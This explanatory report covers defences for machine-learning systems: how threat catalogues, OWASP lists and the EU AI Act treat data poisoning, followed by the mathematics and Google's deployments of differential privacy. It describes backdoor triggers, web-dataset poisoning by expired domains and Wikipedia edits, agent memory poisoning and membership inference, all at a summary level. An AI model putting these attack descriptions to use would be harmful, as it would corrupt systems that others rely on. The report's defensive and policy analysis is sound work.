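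Controls around the model are therefore often the only defences a team can build for itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the idea to ten kinds of agent, from simple computer assistants to software engineers. Its designs restrict each agent to the actions its job requires, in the hope of gaining security without losing too much usefulness. Choosing these restrictions takes fewer resources than training a robust model, but someone on the team still has to be responsible for the choice.

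Recent studies suggest that responsibility remains a problem. *Organization Matters* (2025) examined the work of people who red-team generative AI. Most of Mink and colleagues' participants described companies without such a role, but even where it existed, *Organization Matters* found "resistance, inertia, and mediocracy" in the surrounding organisations. It recommends making red-teaming part of the whole development process instead of treating it as an isolated security task.

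Product managers report some progress on privacy. In the survey for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), about 80 per cent had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice, despite unclear responsibility and a lack of incentives. The most common practice was considering or safeguarding data privacy, at 46.9 per cent, while 38.3 per cent had asked about the limitations of their data or models. One interviewee described a tool that gives each approved data request a number, which is added to the product's record so that security or compliance staff can check it later. This makes the precaution a routine part of product development, so it doesn't depend on whether a developer happens to have heard of it.

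These figures cover responsible AI in general, and asking about a model's limitations does not test it against an attacker. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of the research, calls practice around generative AI "substantially under-studied" and says it is unclear whether earlier findings about expertise and accountability still apply. It calls for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose decisions about defences affect every product built on their models.

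## Standards, threat catalogues and law

Many of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed learned about a subject only when a project, a course or a degree required it. A standard or a law can create such a requirement. Research usually reaches standards and laws in stages. Security organisations list an attack in a catalogue, others turn the catalogue into recommended precautions, and a legislature may eventually make some of them compulsory. Data poisoning has been through all these stages, and in 2024, less than two decades after the first papers on it, the European Union adopted a law that mentions it by name.

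### Data poisoning in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes *ATLAS* (2020), which gives security teams a shared way to describe attacks on AI systems. MITRE added an entry on data poisoning in May 2021 and revised it in July 2026. The current entry covers attackers who add, remove or change training examples, alter labels, or manipulate how a company collects data and feedback.

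The older wording, which still appears in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, was narrower. It described a hidden vulnerability that a trigger in a later input would activate. That description fits a backdoor but not the attack on SpamBayes, one of the oldest poisoning attacks in the literature, which had no trigger and made the filter discard legitimate mail.

MITRE also rates how far each technique has progressed. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown it can work, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident.

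| Technique | Rating |
|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Realized |
| Altering an input by hand | Realized |
| Computing an altered input with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Inserting a backdoor trigger | Demonstrated |
| Membership inference | Feasible |

The second and third rows are consistent with Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers use simple tactics. However, a technique can get the top rating from a single incident, so the ratings don't show how common an attack is.

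The entry doesn't cover how much data an attacker has to change or how often the attack works. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of countermeasures, also gives companies little help with defences. It connects attacks to defences through the files, accounts and other objects they affect, and its page on data poisoning doesn't list any yet. Acting on either catalogue is voluntary.

### NIST's taxonomy

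Vassilev and colleagues include much more of the research. They divide poisoning into four kinds, with identifiers that other documents can cite, and describe the limits of known defences.

| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker does | State of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Makes the model worse at everything | The drop in accuracy usually gives the attack away |
| Targeted | Changes the result for a few chosen inputs | Very hard to stop |
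| Backdoor | Plants a trigger | Many defences, mostly for image models and fixed triggers |
| Model | Changes the model directly | Determined attackers can get around most of them |

An early defence from the SpamBayes researchers checks whether including an example in the training data makes the model less accurate, and leaves the example out if so. Checking 10,000 messages this way takes at least 10,000 extra rounds of training, although each round can use a small sample. Later methods needed less computation.

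Vassilev and colleagues' summary of the SpamBayes attack seems to get at least one detail of the threat model wrong. It describes the attack as white-box, although the basic version assumed an attacker who knew little beyond the victim's language. A security team that relied on the summary might conclude that keeping its data and model secret would protect it.

The taxonomy adds a real attack on the VirusTotal service to those on Tay and Gmail. Somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so attackers could poison them without breaking in. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, so each organisation has to decide that for itself, as well as whether to use the taxonomy.

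### OWASP's lists

OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) lists ten precautions for teams that build on language models. It names two attacks from the research on web-scale datasets: "split-view" poisoning, which includes buying expired domains, and "frontrunning", which includes editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot. It does not include what the attacks cost or how well they worked.

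Some of the precautions are sensible, such as recording where data came from and keeping versions of each dataset to detect later changes. But version control won't reveal that an attacker replaced a picture before the team first downloaded it. To detect this, the team would have to compare the picture's hash with one from the dataset's maintainers, and none of the ten precautions mentions doing so.

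Other recommendations don't fit the problem, so a team could follow the whole list and spend part of its effort on things that have little to do with poisoning. The eighth recommends "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning" for testing robustness. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on users' devices, without collecting their raw data. It isn't a test of robustness, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers designed most model-poisoning attacks for this setting. The tenth recommends letting the model look up documents to reduce false statements, which are mostly a separate problem from poisoning.

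OWASP also uses "poisoning" more broadly than the early papers did, to include tampering with *embedding data*, the numerical form in which an application may store documents for a model to look up. Its separate list for agents, published in December 2025, includes poisoning of an agent's memory and context, and MITRE has an entry for poisoned data in an agent's tools. These attacks have more in common with prompt injection than with poisoning of training data. They can work without any training, so cleaning the training data won't stop them.

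OWASP can't compel anyone to follow its lists, although a customer can write one into a contract. Its members also bring ideas to more formal standards. The founder of OWASP's *AI Exchange* works on the international standards ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 and on European standards for the AI Act. This overlap helps to spread a common vocabulary, but it also means that several documents may recommend the same defence because the same people wrote them. Their agreement is then only weak evidence that the defence works.

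### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must comply. Article 15 wouldn't cover an ordinary spam filter, the best-known early target of poisoning, because it isn't high-risk.

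Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must:

- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life;
- state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use;
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults;
- reduce the risk that a system which keeps learning will be distorted by its own biased outputs;
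- protect it against unauthorised outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities.

For the last of these, providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

The law uses the researchers' names for the attacks but includes very little of what a tester would need. It doesn't specify what share of the training data an attacker can change, or how well the system must work afterwards. Model poisoning also has a different meaning in Article 15, where it refers to tampering with pre-trained components. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for any direct change to a model, most often through false updates in federated learning.

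*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025.

### Evidence an assessor could accept

*Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests that a provider show records of the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of completed robustness tests. Each item is answered yes or no, so a provider whose system easily passed a static test would get the same "yes" as one that ran a hard test.

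For data poisoning, an assessor could also ask where each dataset came from, who could have changed it and whether the files still match their hashes. The most informative evidence would be a trial in which testers poison a copy of the training data. The provider would have to state the attacker's goal and the share of data the testers changed, because the results depend heavily on both. For instance, the simulated attack on a web-image dataset worked more than half the time, even though it changed a share of the data about 4,000 times smaller than the SpamBayes attack did.

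Testers also have to measure more than overall accuracy. If poisoning changes the model's answer for only one picture in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a provider who reported only overall accuracy would miss a successful targeted attack.

In many cases, providers will assess their own compliance with the Act. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own compliance.

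### The postponement and the missing standards

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.

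Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one of the reasons. These standards can make a vague duty specific. When the Commission publishes a reference to a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards that support the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity with the draft number prEN 18282. They did not have the set ready for the original deadline of August 2026.

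Standards can also determine who checks a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer can use this option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the technical requirements for high-risk AI. When a manufacturer uses this option, the only tests for poisoning before sale may be those the cybersecurity standard requires.

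The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products in general, offers another route to compliance. If a high-risk system meets that law's conditions, authorities will treat it as also meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so companies don't have to prove the same thing twice. How much this protects against poisoning will depend on how seriously the manufacturer considers that attack in its general security assessment.

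A company that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting Article 15 unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This exemption could leave poisoning unaddressed in older systems, since a model can take in bad data every time it retrains, and retraining may not count as a change in design.

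### Voluntary texts in Britain and the United States

In January 2025 the UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code with 13 principles. It advises developers who train on public data to record where and when they obtained the data, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. If a website is later reported to have served poisoned files, the record lets developers check whether they used that website. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, and its status as a European Standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

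US federal guidance on poisoning is voluntary too. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) sets out a general process for finding and handling risks. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries published advice on AI data security that draws directly on the web-scale poisoning research. The advice describes the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks and recommends hashes, the fix that OWASP's ten precautions omit. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI.

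| Text | Force | Who is expected to act |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATLAS | Voluntary | Security teams |
| NIST's taxonomy | Voluntary | Anyone who builds, runs or manages AI systems |
| OWASP's lists | Voluntary, unless a contract includes them | Teams that build on language models |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Mainly developers and operators |
| US data-security advice | Voluntary | Organisations that train or run AI systems |
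| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems |

### Adding security to model documentation

A company that downloads someone else's model can't see how the developer protected the training data. Developers often describe a model in a *model card*, a short document with sections on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. The original template has nine sections, none of them about security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, July 2025) proposed adding a security section.

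The new section would cover how attractive the model is to attackers, where its data came from, which defences the developer applied, how many queries users can make, and the results of any security tests. Appel also suggests four questions for *datasheets*, the equivalent documents for datasets. The answer to one would list known successful attacks on the dataset, which would have helped anyone downloading images from expired domains.

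Appel acknowledges that published details of defences may help attackers, that the person who fills in the form may not know the answers, and that many developers ignore the existing templates. She cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations, so fewer than one model in ten had that information. Developers might fill in a security section no more often.

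The proposal also shows how quickly such a template can become outdated. Appel suggests that developers could test their models with Microsoft's Counterfit, which was already inactive by then.

Nobody has yet shown that the extra section makes models safer, but Appel describes a way to find out. An organisation would require the new documentation from some of its teams, launch the same attacks on those teams' systems and everyone else's, and compare the success rates. If it chose the teams at random, the results would be better evidence than most standards have.

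### Have standards changed deployments?

There is little direct evidence that these texts have changed how companies protect their models. Appel concludes from a literature review that the MITRE and NIST frameworks require training and initiative that organisations often lack. OWASP's list has at least affected tools, since garak can use it to group results, but grouping results doesn't itself protect a model.

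In the best-documented response to poisoning research, maintainers added hashes to image datasets without a standard requiring it. But the precaution didn't spread to newer datasets by itself, and a compulsory standard might have helped there. It is too early to judge Article 15 because no provider has to follow it yet.

A more serious objection is that standards may entrench defences that nobody has shown to work. Cleaning the training data is an obvious candidate, because most of the advice includes it. Vassilev and colleagues report that two well-known cleaning methods failed against backdoors in malware classifiers when the attacker did not change the labels. A provider could run one of these methods, document it and truthfully report a measure against data poisoning. If a harmonised standard named the method, the provider would have a legal reason to keep it after researchers had broken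 it, and less reason to pay for something better. This could easily happen, since researchers have broken many published image defences.

Article 15 avoids the danger by not naming any particular defence, but this also makes it hard to test against. Standards writers will have to be more specific. They can safely require access controls, records of where data came from and hash checks, because none of these relies on software to recognise a poisoned example. For defences that do, they could instead specify a test that sets the attacker's goal and the share of data the attacker controls, and requires testers who know how the defence works. They would have to update the test as attacks improved, but a provider whose defence stopped passing would then have to replace it.

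## Differential privacy from definition to products

Unlike most defences, differential privacy comes with a mathematical proof that covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006, and in February 2022 Google released a keyboard model trained under a formal version of the guarantee. To do this, Google needed a new training algorithm and had to decide how strong the guarantee should be, which can't be determined by proof.

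### The definition and a noisy count

Suppose a clinic publishes the exact number of its patients who have diabetes on Monday and again on Tuesday. If only one patient joined in between, anyone who knows this can compare the two counts and learn whether that patient has diabetes. The clinic can prevent this by adding random noise to each count before publishing it.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let $M$ be a computation that involves some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

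$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Under differential privacy, one person's data can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The allowance has to be tiny because a computation that published someone's whole record with probability $\delta$ could still satisfy the definition. Google uses $\delta = 10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion.

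One patient can change the clinic's count by at most 1. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and becomes less likely by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ with each step of 1 away from it. If the true count is 120 with the new patient and 119 without, the likelihoods of any published number $y$ satisfy

$$\frac{p(y \mid 120)}{p(y \mid 119)} = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon|y-120|}}{e^{-\varepsilon|y-119|}} \le e^{\varepsilon},$$

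so the guarantee holds with $\delta = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the published count is within 6 of the truth 95 per cent of the time. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the patient had diabetes could become at most 62 per cent sure. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the count is almost exact, but the same person could become 99.3 per cent sure.

An error of 6 hardly matters in a city with 10,000 diabetics, but it makes the count for a village with 10 nearly useless. Much of the argument about census data comes from this difference.

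Privacy losses also add up. If the clinic publishes ten counts of the same patients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each, the total $\varepsilon$ is 5. Losses from counts of separate groups don't add up this way, because each patient affects only one count.

### Private training step by step

A trained model is also the output of a computation on people's data, so the same definition applies. The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

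1. The software includes each training example in the batch independently, with a small probability.
2. It clips each example's gradient to a length of at most $C$, the step that the privacy libraries had to make fast.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of $zC$. The number $z$ is the *noise multiplier*.
4. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the model.
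5. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and training stops before the total passes the chosen limit.

An unusual example, such as a credit card number that one person typed, may produce a very large gradient. Clipping shrinks it, and the noise hides what is left. Patterns that many people share survive because their gradients add up. If 1,000 examples each push a parameter by 0.1 in the same direction, the total is 100, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes little difference. Ten such examples add up to only 1, which the noise can easily cancel. Private training therefore works best with large batches.

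Engineers often total the cost in a different unit, written ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. If one person can change a sum by at most $\Delta$ and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, releasing the noisy sum costs

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from each step. With a noise multiplier of 7, one step has a loss of $1/98$, or about 0.01. For a person whose data went into 1,000 such steps, the total would be about 10, which is a weak guarantee.

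The random choice in the first step of DP-SGD reduces this cost a great deal, since an attacker doesn't know which batches contained the person's data. Suppose a step would have $\varepsilon = 1$ for anyone in the batch. If each example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in it, the guarantee for the whole dataset becomes

$$\ln\!\big(1 + 0.001\,(e - 1)\big) \approx 0.0017.$$

The proof works only if the software really does choose at random.

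### Why phones needed a different algorithm

Google's keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word as people type. Google trains the models that make these suggestions by federated learning. In each round, a group of phones trains the current model on what their owners have typed, and a server averages the changes they send back. The finished model could still memorise something one person typed often, so Google protects everything on a device as one unit instead of protecting each sentence separately.

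DP-SGD's random sampling doesn't work for training on users' phones, because Google's server can't give every phone the same chance of selection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, explain that a phone can take part only while it meets certain conditions, such as charging on an unmetered connection. Which phones are available also depends on the time of day. In 2020, Google researchers clipped updates and added noise when training production models, and tested the models for memorised text, but they couldn't state a formal privacy guarantee.

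The solution was DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Kairouz and colleagues published in 2021. It doesn't need random sampling. The model after any round depends on the sum of all the updates so far, so the algorithm protects these running totals with noise. It draws one noise value for each round, another for each pair of rounds, another for each block of four, and so on. The total for the first seven rounds needs only three noise values, for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7. After 1,023 rounds, the total contains 10 noise values, compared with 1,023 if the algorithm had added fresh noise in every round.

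The drawback is that each update from a phone affects several blocks. In a run of 1,024 rounds, each update falls into 11 blocks, one of each size. The guarantee is therefore strong only if each phone takes part rarely, and Google controls this with a timer on the phone. After taking part, the phone must wait a set period before doing so again, between two and six days for the models in the paper.

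The published figures for the German model show how the cost adds up. Training took 930 rounds, and a phone could take part at most four times, at least 212 rounds apart. No block of 128 rounds or fewer can contain two of a phone's updates, so across the eight block sizes from 1 to 128, four updates cost $8 \times 4 = 32$ units of $1/98$ each. Larger blocks can contain more than one update. Because the cost depends on $\Delta^2$, two updates in one block cost 4 units and three cost 9. If the phone takes part in the first round and returns as soon as it can, the 256-round blocks add 6 units and the one complete 512-round block adds 9. The total is

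$$\rho = \frac{32 + 6 + 9}{98} \approx 0.48,$$

the same as the value that Xu and colleagues report.

### What Google achieved with Gboard

By 2023 Google had trained and launched more than twenty Gboard language models this way, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Each round used at least 6,500 devices and a noise multiplier of 7. In trials on several languages, the models were about as accurate as ones trained with 500 devices and a multiplier of 0.54. The noise per device is almost the same, but the larger multiplier gives much better privacy if enough phones take part.

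| Model | Estimated devices | Rounds | Most times a device took part | Fewest rounds in between | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| US English, first version | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |
| US English, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |

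People in smaller markets generally got a weaker privacy guarantee. If each round uses 6,500 of 830,000 phones, some phone has to take part again after about 127 rounds at most, however long the timer runs. Brazil has twenty times as many phones, so Google could train for almost seven times as many rounds and still give a stronger guarantee.

Readers are more likely to see privacy guarantees in terms of ε. A standard conversion is

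$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, this formula converts a ρ of 0.2 to 2 into an ε of about 4.5 to 15.6, which slightly overstates ε. For the launched models, ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, which the formula converts to an ε of 5.0 to 14.9. Xu and colleagues used a more exact method and got 4.49 to 13.69.

The loss of quality was small. Google compared its private models for US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English with neural networks trained without differential privacy. The rate at which people picked a suggested word changed by between –0.39 and +0.19 per cent. The rate rose by between 3.3 and 8.3 per cent in five European markets, but the private networks there replaced a much simpler kind of model, so the gain is weak evidence of how differential privacy affects quality.

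Google also trained the models on public web text first, which reduced the number of private training rounds needed by about 1,000 in one test. The guarantee doesn't cover that public text or the privacy loss from trying different settings and choosing the final version, and it's weaker for someone who types on two phones.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, had ρ = 0.81. Xu and colleagues lowered this to 0.35, mainly by lengthening the timer from 24 hours to 144. Google then required differential privacy for every new language model in Gboard. The requirement matters more than any single launch because product teams no longer have to decide whether an attack is likely enough to justify the work.

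Google's first launch came less than a year after DP-FTRL was presented at a conference in 2021, and few other companies could have done this as quickly. Several of DP-FTRL's inventors worked on the deployment, and Google already had millions of phones taking part in training. The models were also very small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

### VaultGemma and secure hardware

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model it had trained with JAX-Privacy. Because the training data was in a data centre, Google could sample it at random and use DP-SGD. In the announcement, Google reported an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about $10^{-10}$.

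That ε is lower than any of the Gboard values, but the guarantee covers much less. It applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text, while Gboard's applies to everything on a device. If ten of the training sequences came from the same person, ε for that person could be as high as 20. The definition also allows a fact that appears in many sequences to end up in the model.

Google found that VaultGemma performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training reduced a next-word predictor's performance by an amount almost too small to measure, but a five-year gap would rule out most uses of a general chatbot. VaultGemma shows that private training works for a model of its size, but it is weaker evidence of adoption than Gboard because Google released it for others to build on and did not announce it as part of a product.

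Work on phones has moved towards secure hardware. Gboard's original guarantee depends on Google's server adding the noise correctly, which users can't check. For two of the models in the 2023 paper, Google added *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the phones' updates but not any individual update. This made training notably slower, and users still had to trust the server to follow the protocol.

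Zhang and colleagues described a possible next step, the *trusted execution environment*. This is an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. A phone could let the program decrypt its data only after checking that the program adds the promised noise. In 2025 Google began using such a system in Gboard to discover new words that many people type.

Federated learning was originally meant to keep data on the phone, but the phone now uploads it in encrypted form. In return, outsiders can inspect the program, and the server can control how often each phone's data enters the computation without relying on a timer. It could also sample at random, which was the original difficulty. But users depend on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from secure processors.

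### Auditing a guarantee

A proof doesn't cover mistakes in the code, so JAX-Privacy's tests add unusual examples to the training data and try membership inference on them. To measure how much the model leaks, an auditor can toss a coin for each unusual example to decide whether to include it, train the model, and run an attack that guesses which ones were included. Choosing the examples at random avoids the flaw that Meeus and colleagues found in tests on language models.

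Two numbers describe the result. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of included examples that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded examples that it wrongly identifies. If $S$ in the definition stands for all the models about which the attack would answer "included", the definition becomes

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

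Suppose the attack identifies 30 per cent of the included examples and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others as included. When δ is negligible, ε must be at least $\ln 30$, or about 3.4. If the developer had claimed an ε of 2, either the code or the proof would be wrong. The audit would not contradict a claimed ε of 8, though a better attack might.

Auditors also have to allow for chance. With 1,000 included and 1,000 excluded examples, rates of 30 and 1 per cent mean 300 correct identifications and 10 false ones. The true rates could plausibly be as close together as 27.2 and 1.8 per cent. Treating the examples as independent, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that ε is at least 2.7.

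The same inequality limits the share of members that even the best possible attack can identify at a given ε. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 7.4 per cent for an ε of 2 and 89 per cent for an ε of 4.49. For the higher Gboard values it is above 99.9 per cent, so they guarantee almost no protection.

However, this makes Gboard's guarantees look much weaker than they are. An ε calculated at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ has to hold for extremely unlikely outcomes, and an attacker who can tolerate false positives in 1 per cent of cases isn't relying on those. For Gaussian noise, the exact limit on the true-positive rate is

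$$\Phi\!\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\big),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The last column of the table applies this to three of the values that Xu and colleagues report. It treats all the noise in training as a single Gaussian release, an assumption that also reproduces their values of ε.

| ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Limit on TPR from ε alone | Limit on TPR for Gaussian noise |
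|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 89% | 5.3% |
| 0.89 | 9.01 | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 1.86 | 13.69 | over 99.9% | 35% |

An attacker who accepts 1 per cent false positives can identify about one member in nineteen under the strongest guarantee and about one in three under the weakest. The weakest guarantee therefore still leaves a real risk for anyone who has typed something sensitive. A reader who saw only the middle two columns would think the two guarantees offered almost equally little protection.

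### Who should choose ε

There is no consensus on how small ε should be. Xu and colleagues point out that all their models had stronger guarantees than the 2020 US census, for which ρ was above 2.6, or an ε of about 18 by the same formula as before. The comparison is rough because the Census Bureau had to publish detailed tables about the whole population, while Gboard only had to produce small models that predict words.

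In Google's recommended procedure, engineers first run small simulations on public data to find the most noise they can add while keeping the model useful enough. They then increase the noise and the number of devices together until they meet their privacy target. If they can't meet it with the devices available, they accept a less useful model. The final ε therefore depends on how useful they decide the model must be and on how many devices are available.

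Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, argues that the Census Bureau long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. Hart heads the Data Foundation, a non-profit that works on government data. At a public session in August 2026, the bureau's Michael Hawes also called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision".

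Mathematics can show that an ε of 1 limits what an attacker learns more than an ε of 10 does, but not how many errors in local population counts are worth accepting for that protection. Officials making that decision still need the technical staff, because someone who doesn't know the unit of protection, the δ and the kind of noise can easily misread an ε, as the Gboard figures show.

### A public registry of deployments

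Organisations that want to see what others chose when deploying differential privacy have to search through papers, blog posts and talks, which give different details. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public registry of these deployments to solve this. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a prototype with 21 real deployments and had 16 practitioners try it.

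An entry can record the values of ε and δ, the unit of protection, who has to be trusted, how privacy loss adds up over repeated releases, and which published quantities have no protection. Organisations can choose between three levels of detail. The lowest requires only basic facts about the product, such as its name and intended use, and leaves out ε. That makes it easier to join, but an entry at that level would not help much with choosing a value for ε.

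The practitioners were enthusiastic. When Nanayakkara and colleagues asked them to plan a new deployment, they copied settings from similar deployments in the registry, though they disagreed about which ones were similar. Copying has benefits, but a high ε that one company chose for its own reasons could become normal simply because others can point to it. The practitioners also worried about the work of adding an entry and the risk to an organisation that makes its choices public.

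The registry covers only some deployments of differential privacy. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 42 in papers and blog posts, twice as many as they included, and neither count covers deployments that companies haven't published.

NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposed that NIST host the registry and that a public working group check the quality of its entries. A prototype went online with the proposal in September 2025, and NIST took comments until 5 December. A year later, there is no public sign that NIST has adopted the plan or taken over the registry.

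### The US ban on noise in official statistics

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned added noise in statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order doesn't apply to trained models or to companies such as Google. But the 2020 census was probably the best-known use of differential privacy, and the ban shows that a government can withdraw a defence it has adopted even if nobody has broken it.

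From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected census data mainly by *swapping*, or exchanging details between records. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the bureau then found outsiders could reconstruct individual records fairly easily from the published tables. Federal law requires the bureau to keep those records confidential. It tried several replacements for swapping and chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

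The 2020 figures were still less accurate than those from 2010, and the errors were easier to see. Alabama sued to block the method, though the case was later dropped. The state totals that determine seats in Congress had no added noise.

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells both agencies to prefer *coarsening* (publishing less detail, for instance by rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges). They may use *suppression* (withholding a figure) only as a last resort, and may not use noise for any statistical product.

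The ban covers more than differential privacy. The Census Bureau also counts swapping as noise, along with synthetic data when it is the final protection for a published product. Rounding a number up or down at random is still possible with special approval, except for the 2030 census, so the bureau doesn't treat all randomness as noise.

### The government's reasons and the critics' case

The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted that the order gives no specific reason for banning noise beyond the general aim of accurate and objective information. Officials gave their reasons later. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but she did not respond to a request for examples. The Census Bureau's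 *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. Officials have also argued that noise is hard to explain and that users can more easily see the effects of coarsening and suppression.

Coarsening is easier to notice than added noise. A local planner can see at once that a table has combined three counties, but may not notice that a village's count is wrong. However, an exact total for the three counties may be less informative about any one of them than a count for that county with an error of 6. Under differential privacy, an agency can also publish the exact distribution of the noise it added without weakening the guarantee, so users can allow for it.

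Critics expect less data, weaker privacy or both. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives an example of how coarsening can fail even when every published figure combines several businesses. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The northern brewery and the southern bottler are publicly owned. With invented numbers of employees, the agency might publish these totals:

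| Published total | Businesses it combines | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Northern town | Northern brewery and northern bottler | 42 |
| Southern town | Southern brewery and southern bottler | 38 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 48 |
| Bottling | Both bottlers | 32 |
| Publicly owned | Northern brewery and southern bottler | 50 |

No total reveals a single business. But adding the brewing and publicly owned totals counts the northern brewery twice and both southern businesses once. Subtracting the southern town's total therefore leaves twice the northern brewery's staff:

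$$48 + 50 - 38 = 60 = 2 \times 30.$$

The other three numbers follow by subtraction. If each total carried random noise, the same calculation would give only a rough answer.

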